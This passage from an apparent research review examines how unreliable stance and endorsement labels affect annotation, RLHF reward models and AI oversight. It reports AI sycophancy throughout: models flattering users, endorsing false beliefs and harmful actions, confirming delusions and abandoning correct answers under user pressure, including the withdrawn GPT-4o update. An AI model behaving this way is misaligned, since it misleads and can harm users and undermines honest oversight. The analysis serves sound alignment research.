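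Discarding replies that annotators disagree on can also distort counts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies endorse a claim, and annotators disagree on 280, including half of the endorsements. The remaining 720 contain 50 endorsements, so the estimated rate is 6.9% instead of 10%. Endorsements that are only hinted at are especially likely to be discarded.

### One label or the full distribution?

Researchers can instead keep every judgement and train models to predict the distribution of labels, often called a soft label. A majority vote gives the same label to a reply that splits annotators three to two and one on which all five agree. Leonardelli and colleagues report that many researchers now reject reconciling subjective readings. Since 2021, the LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements") competitions have tested models that preserve these different readings.

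There are also good reasons to want a single label. A moderator has to leave a post up or take it down, and under a detailed guideline, an item may have a right answer that some annotators missed. A distribution also mixes defensible readings with mistakes, and mistakes made up 15% of the labels in the textual-inference study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues. Five votes also give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would vote.

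Fifteen teams submitted predictions to LeWiDi-2025. None of its four datasets concerned stance, but in one, annotators judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. The best system's estimate of the share of annotators who called a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that made the same prediction every time. This error is hard to reduce when only a few people label each reply. If 30% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic, the share in a random group of five would differ from 30% by 17 points on average, so even a perfect estimate of the share among all possible annotators would look inaccurate.

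Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time and the baseline 31.6%, and no other team clearly beat the baseline. The winners found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped considerably, while demographic information added almost nothing. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether such systems can predict new annotators' labels.

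Other results depend heavily on which score is used. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models' predictions were closer to annotators' distributions after training on distributions (a distance of 0.36, where zero means identical) than after training on majority labels (0.57). But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found no clear difference in 16 comparisons that used an ordinary accuracy-type score. On the disputed posts in the study by Muhumuza and colleagues, accuracy was 57.9% with majority labels, 57.7% with distributions and 54.5% with a separate prediction for each annotator.

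Those accuracy figures count the majority label as correct, which favours models trained to predict it. The other two models were less overconfident. When the models were wrong about posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", their average confidence was 71% with majority labels, 65% with distributions and 50% with separate predictions.

Label distributions may be more useful for implied meaning. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with an unstated part, label distributions raised the share of implicit arguments a model detected from 61% to 71%. The result is preliminary, and a model can also detect more cases by raising more false alarms.

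Distributions are therefore worth using when the aim is to predict how people will disagree, but the case for them is weaker when the output has to be one label. Either way, researchers should publish the individual judgements, because nobody can recover them from the final label. Other people can then calculate a majority label or change ToxiChat's two-vote threshold.

### How well do language models match human stance labels?

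Small models still tend to do worse than people. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) had two people and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, label 150 sentences about the war in Ukraine. Kappa was 0.77 between the two people, but 0.62 and 0.58 between the model and each person. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), the best open-weight models scored 0.41 for stance towards India and 0.46 towards Pakistan, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for the human coders. The study also tested larger commercial models, but it had used them to help settle the disputed reference labels, so their scores would be too favourable.

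The combined ratings of several models can come close to those of several people. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three models rate the stance of 200 texts. Ratings correlated at 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of models, while the median human and median model ratings correlated at 0.85. The correlation between medians is higher partly because a median is steadier than a single rating. If medians behave like averages, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for the human median and 0.92 for the model median. The two medians would then correlate at about 0.91 if people and models were judging exactly the same thing. The observed correlation is a little lower, which suggests that people and models read the texts slightly differently.

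Conversations are harder to label. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Chinese conversations collected by Ding and colleagues. GPT-5.6 matched 74.7% of the human labels and Claude Sonnet 5 matched 72.5%. GPT-5.6's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three labels, was 73.6, compared with 43.8 for the best system in the corpus's original 2025 paper. If the three labels were equally common, GPT-5.6's kappa with the human labels would be about 0.62, compared with 0.83 between the human annotators. The models could probably do better, because the researchers switched off reasoning and gave them up to 100 comments at a time.

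### Models and the no-stance class

Of GPT-5.6's 655 errors on these conversations, 620 involved the neutral class and 35 confused "favor" with "against". Claude Sonnet 5 made 710 errors, 101 of which confused "favor" with "against". The models had the same difficulty as the annotators of the French tweets, who rarely reversed a stance but often disagreed about whether there was one. Some of the errors may come from the instructions, which told the models to choose "neutral" for ambiguous comments, because the human annotators may have used a different rule.

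Stance can be easier to label in text written by chatbots. *IssueBench* (2025) measured the stance of models' writing on political issues. Its human annotators disagreed on only 2.8% of responses, and Llama-3.1 70B, a 2024 model, almost never labeled a "pro" response as "con".

Some models choose "none" too often. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label tweets about abortion. Humans had labeled 67.5% of the tweets "against", but the models gave that label to only 28% to 44% and overused "none". Kotte attributes this to a learned preference for balanced-looking answers.

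The counts differ greatly in Kotte's study, but part of the gap may come from the labelling rules. The tweets come from SemEval-2016, whose questionnaire let annotators infer opposition from support for something else or from an echoed opinion. A model without those instructions could reasonably choose "none" for some of the same tweets.

### Do models' politics affect their labels?

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that a model's political leanings can't be separated from the stance labels it gives, so it uses models from China, Europe and the United States. This is a sensible precaution, but there are few direct measurements of how a model's leanings affect its labels.

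The closest evidence comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which used two mid-sized models to classify American news articles as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The models' labels matched the human labels for 75% of the articles that people had labelled right-leaning, but only 59% of those labelled left-leaning. On 145 web documents, the figures were 89% and 81%. The models may mistake left-leaning views for neutral ones, but the human labels could also be biased. These labels describe an article's general leaning, so the result may not apply to stance on a particular claim.

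*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) tested older language models, including GPT-3.5, and found that they wrongly associated simple writing with support for marijuana. Dialect affected their stance labels only slightly.

### Do several models make the same mistakes?

A vote among models helps less when their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of independent judges,

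n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman–Brown formula, but ρ there measures how reliable one annotator is, and a higher value is good. Here a higher r means more shared mistakes.

The models had to pick the better of two answers. The errors of ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, correlated at 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, barely more than their average individual accuracy of 92%.

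Models' errors also overlap on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found no such difference among leading models, whose errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Using models from several companies may therefore not reduce the overlap.

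None of these three studies tested stance. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models may share errors, since GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 made 620 and 609 errors involving the neutral class, but the totals don't show whether they failed on the same comments. Such studies also count any departure from the reference label as an error, so if a reply has two defensible readings and the models choose the less popular one, their agreement counts as a shared mistake.

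### Why matching the majority isn't enough

*Beyond Polarization* left out one of four human raters at a time and compared both that rater and a model with the consensus of the other three. The model was at least as close to the consensus as the rater in 150 of 160 comparisons. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three human coders on 14 political labelling tasks. Most of the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and the same texts were difficult for both. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone.

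These results are good evidence that a model can replace an additional annotator of the same kind, although the coders in the second study had no training and didn't discuss difficult cases. They are weaker evidence that the model's labels are right. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are subtly sarcastic. Each human annotator recognises 40% of these and labels 90% of the other 80 correctly, while a model takes all the sarcasm literally and makes no other mistakes. The table compares one annotator's labels and the model's labels with the majority label of five other people.

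| | Matches the majority label | Matches what the writer meant |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 82% | 80% |
| Model | 93% | 80% |

The model agrees with the crowd more often than the person does because it consistently makes the crowd's most common mistake and avoids individual annotators' slips. It is no better than the person at recognising what the writers meant. If researchers used it to count endorsements, it would mislabel every sarcastic reply in the same direction.

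Consistent errors like these can matter more than the average match suggests. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks, including stance, and used the labels to test hypotheses about differences between groups. Even the best models tested led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well human annotators had agreed.

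Those comparisons still used human labels as the standard. To find out whether a model understands replies better than annotators do, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from annotators, such as what the people who wrote the replies say they meant.

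## What do unreliable endorsement labels do to reward data?

Companies train chatbots partly on preference labels. To make one, a human rater reads a user's message and two candidate responses, then picks the better response. If the user has said something false and only one response corrects it, the rater's choice helps determine whether the chatbot is rewarded more for agreeing or for correcting. But the label records only which response the rater picked, not whether the rater thought either one endorsed the false claim.

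Suppose a user writes that vitamin C cured their cold in two days. One response says that colds clear up by themselves and that vitamin C doesn't cure them. The other says, "I can see why you'd credit the vitamin C." A rater who reads the second response as endorsement has a reason to reject it, while one who reads it as polite acknowledgement may prefer it because it seems kinder. Their disagreement about stance enters the training data as a difference in preference, even though nobody asked them about stance.

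### From choices to rewards

A reward model learns from such choices to give every response a score, or reward, which developers then use to train the chatbot. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

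P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)].

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between the two rewards settles at the log-odds of p, the share of raters who prefer A:

r_A − r_B = ln[p / (1 − p)].

A share of 50% gives a difference of 0, a share of 60% gives 0.41, and a share of 90% gives 2.20.

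Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the reward for agreeing relative to correcting can change only through mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If both responses accept the vitamin C claim, the rater's choice teaches the model nothing about endorsement. Mixed pairs may be scarce because candidate responses tend to resemble each other. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that sets of four responses sampled from a model included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, but 60% when they asked for four responses with diverse values. They didn't count corrections, though the same request might produce more of them too.

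### Random errors and shared leanings

Suppose 90% of raters would prefer the correcting response, but 20% of labels flip at random because people misread a response or click the wrong button. The share of labels favoring the correcting response is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The difference in reward drops from 2.20 to 1.05, but the correcting response still gets the higher reward, as it would whenever fewer than half of the labels flip.

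Now suppose raters make no slips, but those who share the user's view pick the endorsing response 80% of the time and the others pick it 30% of the time. If a share s of raters hold that view, the endorsing response gets 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) of the choices. The two responses tie when 40% of raters share the view, and the endorsing response gets 60% of the choices when 60% share it.

The table shows how often each response would win a majority vote as the number of raters grows.

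| Raters per pair | Correcting response wins (20% random flips) | Endorsing response wins (60% share the user's view) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 60% |
| 5 | 89% | 68% |
| 15 | 98% | 79% |

Adding raters corrects random errors but amplifies the leaning that raters share. If developers train on majority labels, the endorsing response's advantage in reward grows from 0.41 with one rater per pair to 1.31 with 15.

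According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), reward modelling commonly assumes that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. This assumption fails if raters hold the user's view more often than the population does. Annotators' politics barely affected stance labels in the largest tests, but raters' beliefs could affect reward labels more, because raters report what they themselves like.

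Random errors can also do more harm than the first example suggests, because they don't affect every quality equally. Suppose raters prefer the more detailed of two otherwise similar responses 80% of the time and make no errors about detail, since length is easy to see. Suppose also that the reward model learns detail and correction from separate comparisons and adds their scores. Detail then adds 1.39 to a response's score. Without errors, a brief correction scores 0.81 more than a detailed endorsement. If 20% of the labels on corrections flip, correcting adds only 1.05, and the detailed endorsement scores 0.34 more.

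Raters' errors about endorsement are probably systematic. Suppose raters choose between a response that endorses a falsehood and one that corrects it. Raters who notice the endorsement reject it 90% of the time, while raters who miss it choose that response 60% of the time because it sounds warmer. If 80% of raters notice a blunt endorsement, the correction wins 80% of the choices. If only 10% notice a hedged one, the endorsement wins 55%. Training on these labels would teach the chatbot to replace blunt endorsements of falsehoods with hedged ones. The numbers are invented, but annotators in several stance corpora had this kind of trouble telling support from no stance.

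### A slight preference can become a strong habit

Training can turn a small advantage in reward into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the chatbot's new probabilities are its old ones multiplied by e^(β × reward) and rescaled to add up to 1, where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If every agreeing response scores Δ more than every correcting one,

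new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βΔ).

Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the 60% panel gives agreeing an advantage of 0.41. The chatbot's rate of agreement rises to 27% when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. A panel that preferred endorsement by only 60 to 40 could therefore produce a chatbot that almost always endorses the claim.

### How often do raters agree on preferences?

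An error rate of 20% is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. A person whose choices flipped at random 20% of the time would also repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The true rate of flips may be lower, because people could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer presumably counted as a change.

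Choices that people had first called "much better" held up in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be chance. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

Agreement between people is similar in two other recent sources. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between human annotators on 300 samples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled a set of comparisons without help from language models matched the original human labels 76% to 81% of the time.

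*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons, but this was calculated after filtering. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. A filter like this can produce agreement even from random judgements. If five people tossed coins to choose between two responses, at least three would always match, and keeping only those three would give a kappa of 1. The real filter is milder, because the scale has six points and some pairs had only three annotators. Still, the 0.89 measures agreement among the labels that were kept, not how well people agree in general.

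In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the unfiltered individual judgements behind two datasets. Weighted kappa was 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. A related dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, has a kappa of 0.88 after the same kind of filtering as HelpSteer3-Preference. Filtering doesn't account for the whole difference, because the 0.39 comes from scores annotators gave each response separately and the 0.88 from direct comparisons.

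Nobody can calculate agreement between raters for some widely used datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list only one annotator per prompt for PRISM and for hh-rlhf, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has judgements from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts.

Inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people give some labels only because they were asked, not because they have a real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of annotators will flip some close majorities, so the 18.6% means little without a comparison with random removal. The large shift in ratings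 is better evidence that the inconsistent annotators leaned one way.

Consistent raters can also cause problems in reward data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. The second annotator might choose the endorsing response every time, and a repeat test wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What reward models do with split preferences

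Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, drew up ten causes, and then labelled 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes.

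| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claims about the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |

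The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. The evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Many pairs that annotators agreed on must also have differed in length.

The list has no category for agreement with the user, though another category may include it. In the example for "two different ways of refusing", a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One response says Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other says the assumption is wrong. The responses differ in how firmly they reject the user's premise, so at least part of this disagreement concerns stance. A separate label for endorsement would show how often this happens.

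Ordinary reward models score two responses nearly as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. For one model trained on HelpSteer2, the average gap between the two rewards was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they preferred different responses and 1.34 when those opposing preferences were strong. It was 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. If raters split because only half of them noticed an endorsement, a model like this would still score one response clearly higher.

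### Do raters reward agreement with the user?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). Sycophancy here means seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed in each of 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, using 23 features that included truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these features which response the rater had chosen.

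Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. But no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. The finding depends on stance labels from a model judge. Random errors in those labels would make the effect look smaller, while a tendency to label any friendly response as agreement would make it look larger.

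Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They showed crowd workers one response that agreed persuasively and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five workers judged each pair, without internet access. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The workers were judging responses to someone else's misconception, so the experiment is weak evidence of how users judge responses to their own beliefs. The test was also hard, because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 agreeing responses.

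Training on such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic chatbot, to select the best of several responses, two forms of sycophancy decreased. But some forms increased during reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

Shapira and colleagues explain how selecting responses by reward can make agreement with a user either more or less common. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring response made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The study didn't trace the reward models' preferences to human raters. The agreeing and correcting responses may also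 have differed in other ways, because a model was prompted to write each kind.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing response more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the response is right. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They present this as a conjecture and don't test it.

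### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When users rate a chatbot's answers to their own messages, the rater always holds the user's view. The endorsing response would then win 80% of the choices in the invented panel. OpenAI added such feedback to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting update within days.

OpenAI completed the release of a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (OpenAI, 2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term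 feedback.

The new model did well in tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same judgement as the new reward. If users like being agreed with, a model that agrees with them will score well on both.

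The episode is good evidence that user approval can conflict with what a developer wants, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the change in the model's behavior. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. It hasn't published a comparison of the model with and without the new reward.

### Sycophancy without human preference labels

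Some of the behaviour appears before developers train models on human preferences, so those preferences can't be the whole explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

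Models began giving in to that objection in later training, but before the preference stage. They already did so after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In the Tülu 3 family, the rate was highest at this point, and preference training then lowered it. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage. Human preferences could still contribute indirectly if the examples came from models that had learned from those preferences. The main tests covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

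Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training can increase sycophancy even when no person chooses between the responses. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For about half of the pairs, the developers simply treated a large model's response as better than a small model's. A GPT model judged most of the rest.

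After this stage, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure from a user rose from 12% to 32%. Training only on the pairs from the large and small models gave 35%, and swapping the winners and losers gave 0.6%. The large model was far more sycophantic than the small one, and the trained model evidently learned this difference. Yet the researchers found no overt sycophantic agreement in the pairs. Someone checking each response for endorsement would have found nothing to correct, so reliable labels can't remove this source of sycophancy.

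### Which remedies would help?

No known study directly tests how reliably people judge endorsement in reward data. Such a study would ask several people whether each response endorses the user's claim, measure their agreement, and check whether the responses they dispute receive the wrong reward. The figures above are for overall preference, which often depends on length or format. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and likewise concluded that it doesn't evaluate how people perceive sycophancy. The case for each remedy is therefore indirect.

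The most promising approach is to rate correctness and endorsement separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored several attributes of each response, using written criteria for every level. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, three annotators judge whether each response is correct. If only one response is correct, it wins. Otherwise, the annotators' preference decides. Under that rule, the response that corrects the vitamin C claim would win even if the other one sounded kinder.

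But raters who believe the claim would mark the wrong response as correct, so they need access to reliable sources. Correctness ratings also don't cover opinions. If a user says that a colleague deserved to be humiliated in public, there is no fact to check, and only an endorsement rating can record whether the response agrees.

Specific questions don't guarantee agreement either. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs, first giving an overall preference and then judging particular attributes. The lowest agreement on any pair was 0.40 for preference and 0.58 for attributes. The researchers had picked nearly all the pairs because model judges disagreed about them, so these figures aren't typical.

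Clearer instructions can help annotators agree. After *Multimodal RewardBench* improved its instructions, all three annotators agreed about correctness in 75% of cases, up from 61%, which is equivalent to a rise in pairwise agreement from 74% to 83%. A written rubric goes further by replacing the general question of which response is better with specific requirements, such as "says that vitamin C doesn't cure colds".

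There is little evidence yet on how rubrics affect endorsement. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) proposes a written specification of the reward for each prompt. In its human check, three non-experts chose which of two responses they preferred overall on 150 prompts, so the check can't show whether the chatbot endorsed fewer false claims. A person or a model judge must also decide whether a response meets the rubric, and judges would still disagree about a response like "Vitamin C works better for some people than others."

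Training on vote shares avoids exaggerating a narrow majority. In the panel where 60% of raters share the user's view, the endorsing response would have an advantage of 0.41, compared with 0.77 under majority labels from five raters. The endorsing response would still score higher because vote shares preserve the raters' bias.

Training on vote shares also doesn't guarantee that a reward model can identify contentious pairs. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on every vote instead of the majority label, the models became less confident even on pairs where people agreed, and were still no better than chance at identifying strongly split pairs. Models that predicted a range of possible rewards for each response did better. The best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers could use such a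 model to find pairs that need review, but it would miss many of them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. If agreeing has a uniform advantage of 0.41, the penalty is also 0.41. This requires software that detects agreement, and they acknowledge that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. If the detector catches blunt endorsements but misses hedged ones, the penalty removes the 0.41 advantage only from the blunt ones.

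Developers could also test where the bias comes from before choosing a remedy. They could show the same mixed pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, and ask everyone whether they believe the user's claim. If only believers favour the endorsing response, hiring different raters or giving them reliable sources should help. If people who reject the claim favour that response too, they are probably rewarding warmth or missing the endorsement, and asking them separately whether the response endorses the claim would show which.

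## How far can oversight of AI systems rest on endorsement labels?

Developers and researchers also label what a chatbot does after training. An oversight label is a judgement of an AI system's output, used to measure, monitor or correct the system's behaviour. Many of these labels are relational. They record whether a response approves of what the user did, accepts a delusion, agrees with an insult, refuses a request or matches the source it cites. Errors matter differently here because a company may intervene in a conversation based on a single label.

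### Approving of what a user did

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models affirmed users' actions. In one example, a Reddit user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up commendable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are historical.

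The target is the user's action, not their opinion of it. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", the chatbot disagrees with the user but approves of the action.

Cheng and colleagues define the action endorsement rate as the share of responses that affirm the action, among those that explicitly affirm it or decline to. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models averaged 87% and human advisers 39%. They describe this as "48% higher", but the gap is 48 percentage points, and the models' rate was more than twice the human one. On 2,000 Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was 0% by design, because the researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the poster. On statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, the models averaged 47%.

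A model judge, GPT-4o, labelled the responses to the advice requests and the harmful statements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how they checked its labels in a preprint with the same title. Two trained students labelled 800 responses as not affirming, explicitly affirming, implicitly affirming or neutral. They agreed on 49%, with a kappa of 0.31. When the researchers kept only the first two labels, agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.67. Most disagreements were between "implicit" and "neutral". Annotators of social media replies have similar trouble with the no-stance class.

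The researchers therefore left both labels out of the main rate. This is reasonable, but it removed 57% to 86% of each model's responses to the advice requests and 64% to 92% of those to the harmful statements. Excluding the labels can reverse a comparison, as the responses to the harmful statements show.

| Model | Affirmed | Not affirmed | Left out | Endorsement rate | Affirmed, share of all responses |
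|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 284 | 218 | 5,919 | 57% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 584 | 1,728 | 4,102 | 25% | 9% |

GPT-5 looks twice as likely as Gemini to endorse a harmful action by one measure and half as likely by the other. Gemini objected openly far more often, while the judge labelled most of GPT-5's responses implicit or neutral. Whether GPT-5 did better depends on whether helping without comment counts as approval, a question the students couldn't answer consistently.

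The finding that models affirm users more than people do is more reliable. On average, models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25% of all responses to the advice requests, compared with 12% for people, although two of the smaller models did so no more often than people.

For the Reddit posts, the researchers avoided the labelling problem by making each model answer with one of two verdicts. When they let the models answer freely and used the judge, the average was 56%, compared with 51% for the forced verdicts. Forced verdicts are easy to count, but users normally get a paragraph, which may be harder to classify.

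Users are unlikely to supply better labels. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and others that found users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants who received sycophantic responses spontaneously described the AI as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who received critical responses.

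### Confirming a delusion

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They defined 28 labels and had a Gemini 3 model apply them. To check the model, three of the researchers labelled each of 560 messages, 20 per label, with the three preceding messages visible.

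One label records whether the chatbot endorses a delusion. It applies only when the chatbot explicitly accepts an impossible or extremely implausible idea and appears to mean it. Fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology don't count. Annotators therefore have to decide whether the idea is delusional and whether the chatbot has accepted it or is role-playing. The second decision is hard in these logs because some users began by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe them.

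The three researchers all agreed on 14 of the 20 messages for this label, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.60. Kappa was 0.93 for whether the chatbot discouraged self-harm, 0.41 for whether it validated violent feelings without endorsing violence, and 0.17 for whether it gave the user or their ideas grand significance. These figures are rough because there were only 20 messages per label. The researchers had also developed the definitions together, so new annotators might agree less.

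Clinicians have judged the broader question of whether a response is desirable. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious distress and agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the share they called desirable, and agreement beyond chance (kappa) depends heavily on it. Kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if the share was half, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if it was 80%.

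"Desirable" covers more than endorsement. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model response denies that this is possible, takes the fear seriously, suggests breathing exercises and recommends talking to a doctor. Two clinicians could agree that the response rejects the delusion but disagree about whether it is too long for someone in a panic. The 71% to 77% agreement rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often clinicians would agree on endorsement alone.

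### Is refusal easier to label than harm?

A refusal label describes how a response relates to a request, and its target is unusually clear because annotators can see the request. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected labels for both refusal and harm on the same 1,725 prompt-response pairs, with three annotators judging each pair.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the response refuse the request? | 0.72 |
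| Is the prompt harmful? | 0.55 |
| Is the response harmful? | 0.50 |

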